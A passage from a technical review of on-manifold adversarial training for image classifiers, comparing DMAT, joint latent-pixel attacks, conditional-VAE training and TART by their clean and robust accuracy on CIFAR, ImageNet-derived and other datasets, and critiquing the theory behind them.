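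Mahler and colleagues trained a VGG11, an 11-layer network, on look-down angles from 10° to 30° and attacked a picture of a pickup truck at a look-down angle of 30° and an azimuth of 100°. After several rounds, the attack reached a picture that the network misclassified. The method also gives the picture's position on the manifold, in this case a look-down angle of 39.36° and an azimuth of 101.22°. They compared this position with a map of the network's predictions at every angle and found that it lay in a region of errors.

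The attack had simply raised the camera by about nine degrees, beyond the angles in the training set. This makes the failure easy to understand, which is rare with pixel attacks. However, the failure is unsurprising, and the geometry came from pictures that the network had never seen. Mahler and colleagues accept that such an example would not be valid for adversarial training.

Their second experiment removed that advantage. They adversarially trained a smaller network on look-down angles from 20° to 30° with random backgrounds, and estimated the manifold of a luxury SUV only from angles in that range. The attack found a view, with a reflection on the vehicle's side, that the network misclassified as a box truck. Mahler and colleagues confirmed that rare training pictures with such reflections often caused the same mistake.

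In the first experiment, the step size was $10^{6.38}$, or about 2.4 million. It was this large partly because the whole gradient typically had a length of about 0.001, and dividing by that length would have allowed a much smaller step size. The other reason is that the tangential component was several orders of magnitude shorter than the whole gradient.

Stutz and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Training brings the loss close to zero on the training images, and if the classifier generalises well, the loss stays close to zero on the manifold around them. A small move along the manifold then barely changes the loss, so the gradient must point almost straight off the manifold. As on FONTS, dimension alone also explains much of this, because a random direction would have a tangential component only about 0.6% of its full length. "Several orders of magnitude" suggests that the gradient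 was closer to perpendicular than a random direction would be, but Mahler and colleagues do not give the ratio.

They present the method as a tool for on-manifold adversarial training, but they did not train a classifier on the images it produces. The adversarial training in the second experiment used ordinary gradient attacks. They therefore did not test whether the method improves clean accuracy, and its value so far is in finding and explaining errors.

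### Choosing a constraint

| Constraint | Fidelity | Extra cost | Label safety | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known transformations | Exact if the data really vary this way, but covers few kinds of change | One resampling per attack step | Good within sensible limits for each parameter | No extra images, but reliable knowledge of what preserves the label |
| Class subspaces | Poor where the manifold curves | One decomposition per class, then small matrix products | Good, because the pixel limit is small | Many more images per class than directions kept |
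| Diffusion maps | Good between closely spaced images | An eigenvector problem in advance, then a comparison with the stored images at every step | Depends on the class manifold, with no limit on distance | Dense samples over a few parameters |
| Generative model | Limited by reconstruction errors and missing images | Training the model, then a pass through the decoder at every step | Depends on the latent radius and on class information | Enough images to train the model |

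The need for dense samples practically rules out diffusion maps for ordinary photographs. The pickup truck's manifold came from about 1,600 views that varied in two parameters, or roughly 40 per direction. At that spacing, covering six parameters would take about four billion images. CIFAR-10's 5,000 images per class, spread over 26 dimensions, amount to fewer than 1.4 per direction, so almost every projection would blend images that have little in common. Simulated data and industrial inspection with a controlled camera are more promising uses.

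Class subspaces take little compute and are easy to reproduce, so they are useful for diagnosis. An experimenter can use them to measure in an afternoon whether a network is weaker in high-variance or low-variance directions. As a training constraint, they offer little beyond a possible small gain in clean accuracy.

Known transformations are the best starting point where they apply, and they are a strong baseline for judging a generative model. If adversarial shifts and rotations raise clean accuracy as much as a search through latent codes does, the generative model was not worth training.

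## What training on on-manifold examples does to accuracy and robustness

Training on on-manifold adversarial examples has raised clean accuracy in some experiments and lowered it badly in others. The main results come from three groups, and the quality of their manifold models explains much of the disagreement. All three found that a classifier trained only on on-manifold examples has almost no resistance to pixel attacks.

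### The training objectives

Lin and colleagues combined on-manifold training with ordinary adversarial training in dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT), which adds the two losses:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)+\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_i+\zeta)),y_i\big)\Big].$$

For each image, PGD takes five steps on the pixels and, separately, five steps on the latent code. The classifier trains on both results, and the loss includes no unaltered images. Dropping the pixel term from the loss leaves only on-manifold training.

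DMAT also has a TRADES version:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\delta}D\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)+\beta\max_{\zeta}D\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_i+\zeta))\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two predictions are. The first two terms are the TRADES loss, and the third penalises changes in the prediction as the image moves along the manifold. At the same $\beta$, two penalties instead of one now trade off against the clean loss.

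Lau and colleagues, several of whom also developed DMAT, combine latent and pixel perturbations in a single image. Their joint attack shifts the latent code, decodes it and adds a pixel perturbation, so the classifier receives $\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)+\delta$.

### Simple images and small training sets

Stutz and colleagues regard an on-manifold adversarial example as an ordinary test error found by a search. On this view, robustness on the manifold is essentially good generalisation, and training for it should lower test error.

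They tested the idea on FONTS, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the task was to classify faces as male or female. They trained small convolutional networks on 250 to 40,000 images and averaged the results of five networks for each training set size. The latent attacks used one VAE-GAN per class and, on FONTS, also the true decoder.

On-manifold training with the true decoder substantially lowered test error on FONTS, most of all when there were few training images. This is expected, because a training set of 250 images has about 25 examples of each letter. That leaves out many sizes and angles, and the attack adds the ones the classifier gets wrong. A training set of 40,000 images already includes most sizes and angles.

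With the VAE-GANs, on-manifold adversarial training kept its benefit on FONTS. The benefit was smaller but still clear on EMNIST, and it mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, whose images are harder to model. Adversarial transformation training restored the benefit on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

Two controls suggest that the adversarial search matters. Applying the same kinds of transformation at random helped less than choosing them adversarially, and random perturbations of the latent code did not help. Accuracy changed only slightly when Stutz and colleagues weakened the search by stopping it at the first misclassified image, or when they trained without any unaltered images.

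As the training set grew, both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST but less so on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were not close enough to the images the classifier actually got wrong.

Finally, they trained on mixtures of ordinary and on-manifold adversarial examples. Adding on-manifold examples raised clean accuracy and reduced robustness to pixel attacks. Mixing the two gives some control over the trade-off, as the weight $\beta$ does in TRADES, but does not remove it.

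### Results on On-Manifold ImageNet

Lin and colleagues moved to larger and more varied pictures with On-Manifold ImageNet, whose images StyleGAN generated from stored codes. They trained ResNet-50 networks for up to 20 epochs, with a pixel limit of 4/255 and a latent radius of 0.02. The clean accuracies below are for generated test images:

| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | Worst case | Latent attack |
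|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 38.80% | 7.23% |
| On-manifold, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 20.19% |
| On-manifold, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 27.53% |
| DMAT | 77.96% | 37.86% | 36.66% | 20.53% |

In the worst-case column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all three pixel attacks: PGD-50, a single-step attack and PGD with momentum. The latent attack takes 50 steps within the training radius.

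DMAT's clean accuracy is 4.65 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training, but its robust accuracy is 1.02 points lower under PGD-50 and 2.14 points lower in the worst case. With 7,200 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point, so the drop under PGD-50 could be due to chance, but the gain in clean accuracy is too large for that. This sampling error does not include variation between training runs. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper complained that the statistical significance of the figures was unclear.

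Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 1.41 points here. DMAT improved on ordinary adversarial training by more than three times that much and finished well above standard training, so most of its gain must come from something other than recovering the lost accuracy. The on-manifold examples probably worked as extra training data, which would have helped a standard classifier too.

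The supplement to Lin and colleagues' paper supports this reading. DMAT's clean accuracy was 79.84% with a pixel limit of 1/255, 79.29% at 2/255, and 77.96% at 4/255. Training for pixel robustness still lowers clean accuracy in DMAT, by about as much as it does without on-manifold examples, but from a higher starting point.

A much cheaper method achieves most of the same gain. Lau and colleagues ran interpolated adversarial training on this data set. It trains on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion (a technique called mixup), and includes clean images as well as adversarial ones. It has no generative model, yet it came within about a point of DMAT's clean accuracy and almost equalled its robust accuracy:

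| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMAT | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 76.75% | 37.58% | 9.41% |
| TRADES, run by Lin and colleagues | 69.88% | 46.06% | 8.92% |
| TRADES, run by Lau and colleagues | 72.34% | 47.76% | 10.04% |
| DMAT with TRADES | 73.17% | 42.57% | 26.82% |
| Joint attack with mixup | 73.72% | 50.85% | 23.92% |

The measured effect of the on-manifold term depends on which of the two TRADES runs is the baseline. Compared with the first, adding the term raised clean accuracy by 3.29 points and lowered robust accuracy by 3.49. Compared with the second, it raised clean accuracy by less than a point and lowered robust accuracy by more than five. Both runs used $\beta=6$ and much the same training recipe, so differences of two points between methods are not very reliable unless someone has repeated the training.

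Lau and colleagues' joint attack with mixup produced the most favourable result for combined training. It beat the better TRADES run by 1.38 points in clean accuracy and 3.09 points in accuracy under PGD-50. However, the same generator produced both the training and test images, and nobody tested these networks with AutoAttack.

### Why the weaker attack gave the highest accuracy

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, training against a one-step latent attack gave the highest clean accuracy, 80.77%. Training against the stronger five-step attack gave better resistance to latent attacks, but clean accuracy was 2.67 points lower than with the one-step attack.

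The settings in the supplement suggest a reason. The one-step attack has a radius of 0.02 but a step size of only 0.005. If it starts at a random point within the radius, as the supplement's formula for the latent attack does, a typical entry of the starting perturbation is 0.0115, more than twice the length of the step. The training examples would then be mostly random variations with a slight adversarial tilt. If the attack instead starts from the original code, it uses only a quarter of the allowed radius. In both cases the classifier trains on fairly mild changes. (The listed step size could also be a slip, since a one-step attack normally moves by the full radius.)

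Mild changes may help clean accuracy more because a thorough search finds weak points in the generator as well as the classifier. One reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper worried that the latent attack might partly exploit odd behaviour in StyleGAN, which a classifier doesn't need to be robust to. The attack could also change an image's true class, as happened with Stutz and colleagues' single VAE-GAN for all classes. After five-step training, the classifier got only 27.53% of images right under the 50-step latent attack, and some of the remaining failures may be malformed or ambiguous images.

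In other experiments, Lin and colleagues raised DMAT's latent radius from 0.005 to 0.01 and then 0.02, and clean accuracy rose from 76.24% to 77.34% and 77.96%. They conclude that a stronger on-manifold attack is better, which seems to contradict the earlier finding. But a larger radius also widens the range of random starting points, so greater variety in the training images could explain both findings, with a long adversarial search adding little or doing some harm.

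The obvious control for on-manifold adversarial training is to train on random latent perturbations, without an adversarial search. Lin and colleagues did not report this control for On-Manifold ImageNet. Lau and colleagues report results for both kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10, using the normalising flow Glow. Clean accuracy was 95.2% with standard training, 96.3% with random latent perturbations and 96.6% with adversarial ones, so random perturbations were enough for most of the gain. Stutz and colleagues found no benefit from random latent noise on FONTS and EMNIST, so whether it helps may depend on the data and the generative model.

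### Why pixel attacks still succeed

On-manifold training leaves a classifier open to pixel attacks because none of its training images differ in the directions those attacks use. A linear classifier shows the mechanism. Suppose images have three pixels and the third is always 0. The classifier computes the score

$$s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$$

and chooses class A if $s$ is positive. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_3$ is proportional to $x_3$, which is 0 in every real image and every on-manifold example. Training therefore adjusts $w_1$ and $w_2$ but leaves $w_3$ at its random starting value, unless some other rule, such as weight decay, shrinks it.

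A linear classifier with weights $(1,\,0.5,\,4)$ gives the image $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0)$ a score of 0.5. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 can lower the score by $0.1\times(1+0.5+4)=0.55$, which makes it negative and changes the predicted class. Without the third weight, the attacker could lower the score by only 0.15. Ordinary adversarial training would have reduced the third weight because its examples include images with a nonzero third pixel.

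Photographs have thousands of such directions, so the measured robustness is close to zero. Lin and colleagues' five-step network had 0.25% accuracy under PGD-50. Xiao and colleagues used MNIST, whose manifold is easier to model, and on-manifold training gave 96.78% accuracy under a latent attack but 2.11% under pixel PGD.

The reverse failure has a simpler cause, which is that ordinary adversarial training protects against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, while latent perturbations can be much larger. The 7.23% accuracy under the latent attack shows that the two attacks cover different images, but not that the classifier is more vulnerable to changes along the manifold than to other changes of the same size.

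### Unseen attacks and original photographs

Lin and colleagues also tested attacks that none of the networks had met in training. Each runs an optimisation of 200 steps to find the most damaging version of a certain distortion, such as fog, snow, an elastic warp or a change in JPEG compression. They applied them to the generated test images and to the original photographs:

| Attack | Ordinary, generated | DMAT, generated | Ordinary, originals | DMAT, originals |
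|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.31% | 77.96% | 71.08% | 74.72% |
| PGD-50 | 38.88% | 37.86% | 37.32% | 34.63% |
| Fog | 19.76% | 31.78% | 23.28% | 36.25% |
| Snow | 46.39% | 51.19% | 45.88% | 50.56% |
| Elastic | 50.32% | 56.09% | 46.72% | 54.14% |
| Gabor noise | 50.43% | 51.61% | 46.17% | 45.39% |
| JPEG | 10.23% | 14.31% | 9.00% | 13.29% |
| $\ell_2$ | 41.98% | 51.36% | 39.72% | 48.42% |

DMAT did better against every unseen attack on generated images and against all but one on photographs. (Lin and colleagues also give results for an $\ell_1$ attack, but the figures for all four adversarially trained networks are identical on generated images and photographs, which looks like a copying error.)

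A NeurIPS reviewer of the Lin and colleagues paper asked whether the manifold mattered or whether any second type of attack would have helped. Adversarial rotations or a second norm would be a suitable control. Lau and colleagues' results for interpolated adversarial training give a partial answer. On generated images, it raised accuracy under fog to 27.07%, a gain more than half as large as DMAT's, and under JPEG to 13.33%, a gain about three quarters as large. Against $\ell_2$ attacks it reached 43.24%, far below DMAT. On-manifold examples seem to add some robustness that blending images does not.

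The test on photographs matters most for practical use, but its results are hard to interpret because Lin and colleagues trained every network on reconstructions, leaving no baseline trained on photographs. DMAT scored 74.72%, 7.5 points above the network with standard training, which scored 67.21%. Ordinary adversarial training also beat the standard network, by almost four points, although it usually lowers clean accuracy. Standard training had probably picked up details peculiar to StyleGAN's output, which adversarial training of any kind discouraged.

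Someone classifying real photographs would train on them. A standard network trained and tested on the originals would have no mismatch between training and test images, and the photographs contain details that the reconstructions lack. Such a network might well match or exceed DMAT's 74.72%, the same accuracy that standard training achieved when the training and test images were both reconstructions. The one-step on-manifold network, at 79.15% on photographs, is more likely to beat that baseline, but it has no pixel robustness.

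A fair test of combined training should also compare it with ordinary adversarial training on the photographs. A reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper made this point and doubted that training on projected images would do better. When tested on the photographs, DMAT had 3.64 points higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training but 2.69 points lower accuracy under PGD-50, a worse trade-off than on generated images. The interpolation test is needed to determine whether a weaker pixel attack would have given the same clean accuracy with a similar loss of robustness.

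### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Xiao and colleagues ran similar experiments with conditional VAEs, and the clean accuracy of their classifiers fell sharply:

| Data and training | Clean | PGD | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10, on-manifold | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
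| CIFAR-100, standard | 67.26% | 7.31% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary adversarial | 50.85% | 27.27% | 4.18% |
| CIFAR-100, on-manifold | 45.21% | 1.21% | 10.75% |
| CIFAR-100, combined | 48.34% | 25.55% | 10.12% |

On-manifold training lowered clean accuracy by 12.87 points on CIFAR-10 and 22.05 points on CIFAR-100. Ordinary adversarial training lowered it less on both datasets. Combined training had lower clean accuracy and lower accuracy under PGD than ordinary adversarial training. It did better only against latent attacks, which used the same weak generative model that produced the training examples.

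The likely cause is the blur in their VAE's output, since training on blurred images of frogs and trucks prepares a classifier poorly for sharp test images.

Lau and colleagues ran DMAT itself on CIFAR-10, with a GAN as the model of the manifold, and it was again worse than ordinary adversarial training:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 84.15% | 49.85% | 44.71% |
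| DMAT | 82.77% | 45.01% | 34.08% |
| Joint attack with Glow | 82.75% | 53.15% | 47.47% |
| TRADES | 82.86% | 53.88% | 48.87% |

DMAT's robust accuracy was 10.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, whereas that of ordinary adversarial training was only 5.1 points lower. PGD may therefore overstate DMAT's robustness in particular. The same problem may affect the main result on On-Manifold ImageNet, because the pixel attacks in Lin and colleagues' worst-case test all follow the gradient of the loss, and two are closely related to PGD. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper praised the data set but rejected the claim that the defence works, without giving a reason. The later CIFAR-10 results make that doubt seem reasonable, although the GAN's inexact reconstructions may explain some of the lost robustness.

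Training with the joint attack, using Glow, raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.76 points over ordinary adversarial training and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. TRADES did slightly better on both measures without a generative model. Adding the joint attack to TRADES changed clean accuracy from 82.86% to 82.70% and AutoAttack accuracy from 48.87% to 49.10%, so on-manifold perturbations added almost nothing to the stronger baseline.

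The third block of results in Xiao and colleagues' main table, labelled ImageNet, repeats Lin and colleagues' results, so it is not independent confirmation of DMAT. Fifteen of the 16 accuracies are identical, and Xiao and colleagues state in their appendix that the results are those of DMAT. The remaining accuracy, for the on-manifold network under PGD, is given as 0.03% instead of 0.25%, and 0.03% is Lin and colleagues' figure for their one-step network. Despite the label, the images are the ten-class reconstructions, not the full ImageNet collection.

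### How manifold quality explains the disagreement

Xiao and colleagues' Gaussian model shows what a perfect model of the manifold can do and how an imperfect one goes wrong. Suppose first that the data vary only in directions that the latent code covers. On-manifold adversarial training then makes the classifier overestimate the variance in each direction by the same factor,

$$\frac12+\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac1L+\frac14},$$

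where a larger $L$ again means a weaker attack. For $L=10$ the factor is 1.19. All the classifier's weights shrink in proportion, so no decision changes. With a perfect manifold and unlimited data, on-manifold training therefore does nothing for clean accuracy in this model, good or bad. Any benefit has to come from limited data, which agrees with what Stutz and colleagues found on FONTS.

Now suppose the code leaves out some directions whose average variance is $\sigma^2$. In a direction that the code does cover, with true variance $\lambda$, the reconstructions have the smaller variance $\lambda'=(\lambda-\sigma^2)^2/\lambda$, and the trained classifier estimates the variance as

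$$s=\frac{\lambda'}{2}+\frac{\lambda-\sigma^2}{L}+\frac{\lambda'}{2}\sqrt{1+\frac{4(\lambda-\sigma^2)}{\lambda'L}}.$$

When $\sigma^2=0.1$, $L=10$ and two covered directions have variances 10 and 0.2, the classifier estimates the variances as about 11.7 and 0.07. The first estimate is close, but the second is only about a third of the true value, so the classifier relies far too heavily on that direction. If the class means lie one standard deviation either side of zero in both directions, clean accuracy on real data falls from 92.1% to 89.3%.

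The published changes in clean accuracy from on-manifold training alone follow roughly this pattern:

| Images | Generative model | Change from standard training |
|---|---|---|
| On-Manifold ImageNet | StyleGAN, exact by construction | +3.38 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Glow, exact reconstructions | +1.4 |
| MNIST | Conditional VAE | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE-GAN | −1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conditional VAE | −12.87 |
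| CIFAR-100 | Conditional VAE | −22.05 |

The first row is from Lin and colleagues, the Glow and VAE-GAN figures are from Lau and colleagues, and the rest are from Xiao and colleagues. The results also differ because of differences in network, training recipe and share of unaltered images. For instance, the unaltered images in Stutz and colleagues' method may be why the VAE-GAN lost only one point while the conditional VAE lost almost 13.

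Glow gave the best result on CIFAR-10 even though the flow does not confine perturbations to a low-dimensional manifold, so faithful reconstruction seems to matter more than a strict constraint. In the same comparison, two simpler augmentations, mixup and Cutout (which blanks out part of each training image), reached 95.9% and 96.0%. Adversarial perturbations through Glow reached 96.6%, only 0.6 points more than Cutout, and required much more computation.

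### Related results from 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no direct replication of DMAT from 2025 or 2026, but two related methods test parts of the idea.

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* steers its pixel attack by subtracting a penalty from the attacker's objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,\min_z\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-G_y(z)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

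Here $\phi$ gives the classifier's internal features for an image, and $G_y$ is a small generator of features for class $y$. The attack therefore tends to find perturbations whose features still look typical of the class. A feature generator is much easier to train than an image generator, and blur in decoded images is not a problem because the classifier never trains on them.

On a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, the penalty alone changed clean accuracy from 56.10% to 56.30%, which is within the variation between runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 25.90% to 27.60% overall and from 12.10% to 15.80% for the rarest classes. The full method, which also spaces the classes evenly in feature space, reached 62.30% clean accuracy and 34.60% under AutoAttack. The gain in clean accuracy is surprisingly large, since spacing the classes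 evenly raised it by only 0.4 points on its own.

The penalty probably does not measure distance from a manifold. According to the paper, each generator is trained to minimise the squared distance between $G_y(z)$ and the features of real images, with $z$ drawn at random and independently of the image. The best solution ignores $z$ and always returns the average feature vector of the class. If the code follows the formula, the penalty just keeps adversarial examples close to that average.

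Zhou and colleagues trained detectors of AI-generated images on adversarial outputs of Stable Diffusion, which raised average accuracy from 79.19% without adversarial training to 94.63%. Training on pixel-space attacks, including PGD, also helped, but by much less. The gain from the Stable Diffusion outputs is far larger than any of those above for object classification, but detecting generated images avoids the problems of changed labels and reconstruction error.

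## Selecting training examples by how far they point along the manifold

A classifier that trains on decoded images also learns the decoder's blur and omissions. Yi and colleagues propose Tangent Direction Guided Adversarial Training (TART), which avoids this problem by training only on photographs, either original or attacked with ordinary PGD inside the norm ball. It uses a model of the manifold only to choose between the two versions of each photograph. Yi and colleagues argue that perturbations with large normal components distort the decision boundary and so lower clean accuracy, which contradicts the view that classifiers should train on normal perturbations.

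### The algorithm

TART computes a tangent space for every training photograph before training starts. Yi and colleagues first train a convolutional autoencoder that compresses a CIFAR-10 photograph into a latent code of 128 numbers and expands it again. For each entry in a photograph's code, they decode several nearby values, keeping the other entries fixed, and run a principal component analysis on the decoded images. These images lie along a short, nearly straight curve in pixel space, so the first component, the direction in which they spread out most, approximates the direction of the curve. It becomes one column of the photograph's matrix $A$ of tangent directions.

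Automatic differentiation would give these directions without sampling. The code listing in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) differentiates the decoder to get one tangent vector per latent entry. This should work because, as *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains, the decoder of an ideally trained autoencoder can reach every point of the data manifold, so its derivative maps small changes in the latent code to tangent vectors.

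*Fairwashing Explanations* also keeps only the strongest directions, as many as the manifold has dimensions, whereas TART keeps all 128. Suppose a small change in one latent entry moves the decoded image by 5 units, while the same change in another entry, which the autoencoder hardly uses, moves it by 0.001. Both principal components have length 1, so the projection treats the two directions as equally good. If the autoencoder uses fewer than 128 entries, part of the estimated tangent space is arbitrary.

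During training, PGD finds a perturbation $\delta_i$ for every photograph $x_i$ in the batch. TART projects it onto the photograph's tangent space and takes the length of the projection, $TC_i$, as the tangential component. The classifier then trains on

$$x_i^{**}=\begin{cases}x_i+\delta_i&\text{if }TC_i\ge\text{the batch median},\\ x_i&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In a batch of four photographs with tangential components 0.22, 0.31, 0.36 and 0.45, the median is 0.335. The classifier trains on the attacked versions of the two photographs above the median and the clean versions of the two below it. The batches and the classifier keep changing, so the same photograph may be attacked in one epoch and clean in the next.

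### Storage, time and data augmentation

The projection matrix $A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$ for one CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 × 3,072 entries. Yi and colleagues instead store two 3,072 × 128 factors, $A(A^\top A)^{-1}$ and $A$. With 32-bit numbers, the factors take 3.1 megabytes per photograph, or about 157 gigabytes for the 50,000 training photographs, compared with 1.9 terabytes for the full matrices. TART uses only the length of the projection of $\delta$, which equals $\|Q^\top\delta\|$ for any orthonormal basis $Q$ of the tangent space. Storing only $Q$ would halve the space needed.

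Storage grows with the size and number of images. At the same latent dimension, storing the two factors for ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, each with 150,528 colour values, would take nearly 200 terabytes.

Once the tangent spaces are stored, training is only moderately slower. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 507 seconds with TART and 406 with ordinary adversarial training, which Yi and colleagues report as a 1.24-fold increase. TRADES took 722 seconds. TART doesn't shorten the attack, because it must perturb every photograph before discarding half of the perturbations.

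The greater drawback is the loss of data augmentation. Most CIFAR-10 training recipes randomly crop and flip the photographs in each epoch, but a stored tangent space applies to only one fixed version of a photograph. Yi and colleagues therefore trained all their CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers, including the baselines, without augmentation.

This makes every accuracy lower. Under AutoAttack, their ordinary adversarial training scored almost nine points lower than Lau and colleagues'. The networks may differ, but that gap is far larger than any gain from TART. Someone with a well-tuned baseline could easily lose accuracy by adopting TART as published.

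Some augmentation should still be possible. Flipping a photograph also flips its tangent vectors, so one can flip the perturbation back and project it with the stored matrices. This also works approximately for small shifts, except for the pixels that move out of the frame.

### Results on photographs

On CIFAR-10, Yi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-32-10 for 100 epochs with seven PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also tried two other ways of assigning the limit. TART-75 trains on attacked versions of the top 75% of each batch instead of the top half. TART-prop attacks every image, with a limit proportional to its tangential component.

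| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 81.53% | 37.06% | 35.89% |
| TART | 83.47% | 37.72% | 36.58% |
| TART, 64 latent entries | 83.13% | 37.21% | 35.85% |
| TART-75 | 82.14% | 37.99% | 36.79% |
| TART-prop | 83.38% | 37.30% | 36.08% |

TART raised clean accuracy by 1.94 points, far more than the standard deviation of about 0.2 over three runs. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, by 0.69 points. A network with standard training reached 90.72% clean accuracy, so TART recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

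On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, TART recovered more than half of the clean accuracy lost to ordinary adversarial training. Yi and colleagues used VGG-16, a 16-layer network, with a perturbation limit of 0.01. Clean accuracy was 55.97% with standard training, 49.94% with ordinary adversarial training and 53.19% with TART. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.34% with ordinary adversarial training and 25.11% with TART, a difference small enough to be chance.

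Those are the clean accuracies after the last epoch. At their best checkpoints, ordinary adversarial training reached 53.18%, almost exactly TART's accuracy after the last epoch, and TART reached 56.04%. Part of the gap at the last epoch could therefore come from overfitting late in training, although TART is also ahead at the best checkpoints.

Yi and colleagues also combined TART with the methods TRADES, MART and GAIRAT on CIFAR-10. MART adds a penalty on images the classifier gets wrong, and GAIRAT gives more weight to images that PGD can fool in few steps. Clean accuracy rose in all three cases, including from 81.37% to 83.14% with GAIRAT. Accuracy under AutoAttack also rose, from 37.80% to 38.26% with TRADES, from 34.28% to 35.86% with MART and from 36.03% to 36.26% with GAIRAT.

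TART's gain in clean accuracy when combined with TRADES could come simply from a weaker penalty. When TART sets a photograph's perturbation limit to zero, the attacked and clean versions are identical, so the KL term is zero. If Yi and colleagues applied their rule as written, half of the photographs contributed no penalty, which on average is like reducing the weight $\beta$ from 6 to 3. Reducing $\beta$ raises clean accuracy even without tangent spaces, so TRADES with $\beta=3$ would be a natural baseline. The small rise in robust accuracy is harder to explain this way.

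### The total-variation bound

Yi and colleagues give a theoretical argument for avoiding large normal components. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the distribution of clean images and $\mathcal{Q}$ the distribution of the images used in training. Consider a problem with two classes in which the same rule assigns the true labels under both distributions, and let $R_\mathcal{P}(f)$ and $R_\mathcal{Q}(f)$ be a classifier's error rates. They prove that

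$$|R_\mathcal{P}(f)-R_\mathcal{Q}(f)|\le 4\,TV(\mathcal{P},\mathcal{Q}).$$

The total variation distance $TV$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Yi and colleagues conclude that training images should stay close to the clean distribution, and that training should therefore avoid examples with large normal components.

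The inequality is true but does not support that conclusion. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once $TV$ exceeds 1/4. Clean images all lie on the manifold. If every adversarial image lies off it, the manifold has probability 1 under the clean distribution and 0 under the adversarial one, so $TV=1$ and the bound is 4.

An image barely off the manifold contributes as much to total variation as one far from it, so total variation cannot rank adversarial examples by their normal components. That ranking is the only thing TART requires from the theory.

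The bound also gives no reason to prefer TART to a random choice of which images to attack. If half the photographs stay clean and the attacked half leaves the manifold, $TV$ is 1/2 whichever half the algorithm attacks. The constant 4 is unnecessary, because the loss for each image lies between 0 and 1 and the difference in error is therefore at most $TV$. Even this sharper bound allows clean and training error to differ by 50 percentage points, whether the attacked half is chosen by TART or at random.

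The inequality also compares one classifier's error on two distributions, and shrinking that difference would not by itself improve clean accuracy. Adversarially trained classifiers normally do better on clean images than on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with ordinary adversarial training had an error of about 18% on clean images and about 64% under AutoAttack.

Yi and colleagues motivate the method with a plot of a VGG-16's loss against the average tangential component of each batch of adversarial examples. The loss tended to be lower when the tangential component was larger, which they take as a sign that tangential perturbations do less harm. But the plot shows how much the attacks hurt an existing classifier, not how much training on them would lower clean accuracy.

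### How much the perturbations differ

Selecting examples by direction can help only if the perturbations' directions differ enough. Yi and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10 and measured the angle between each perturbation and the manifold's tangent space, where 0° is entirely along the manifold and 90° is perpendicular to it. The angles ranged from 57° to 81°, with a mean of 74°.

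The proper comparison is with a random direction. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction makes an angle of roughly $\arccos\sqrt{k/d}$ with a $k$-dimensional subspace. With $k=128$ and $d=3{,}072$, this is

$$\arccos\sqrt{128/3072}\approx78^\circ.$$

On average, adversarial perturbations pointed slightly more along the estimated manifold than random ones would. About 7.6% of their squared length was tangential to it, compared with 4.2% for a random direction. The mean angle of 74° is therefore not evidence that attacks are biased away from the manifold.

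The spread of the angles is more informative. Random directions would nearly always fall between 76° and 80°, so a range from 57° to 81° reflects real differences between photographs. But these differences may have little to do with each photograph's own tangent space. Autoencoders tend to produce smooth images, so a perturbation with smooth patches may align with almost any tangent space the decoder gives. Projecting each perturbation onto a different photograph's tangent space would test this, because if the angles barely changed, TART would be selecting for smoothness.

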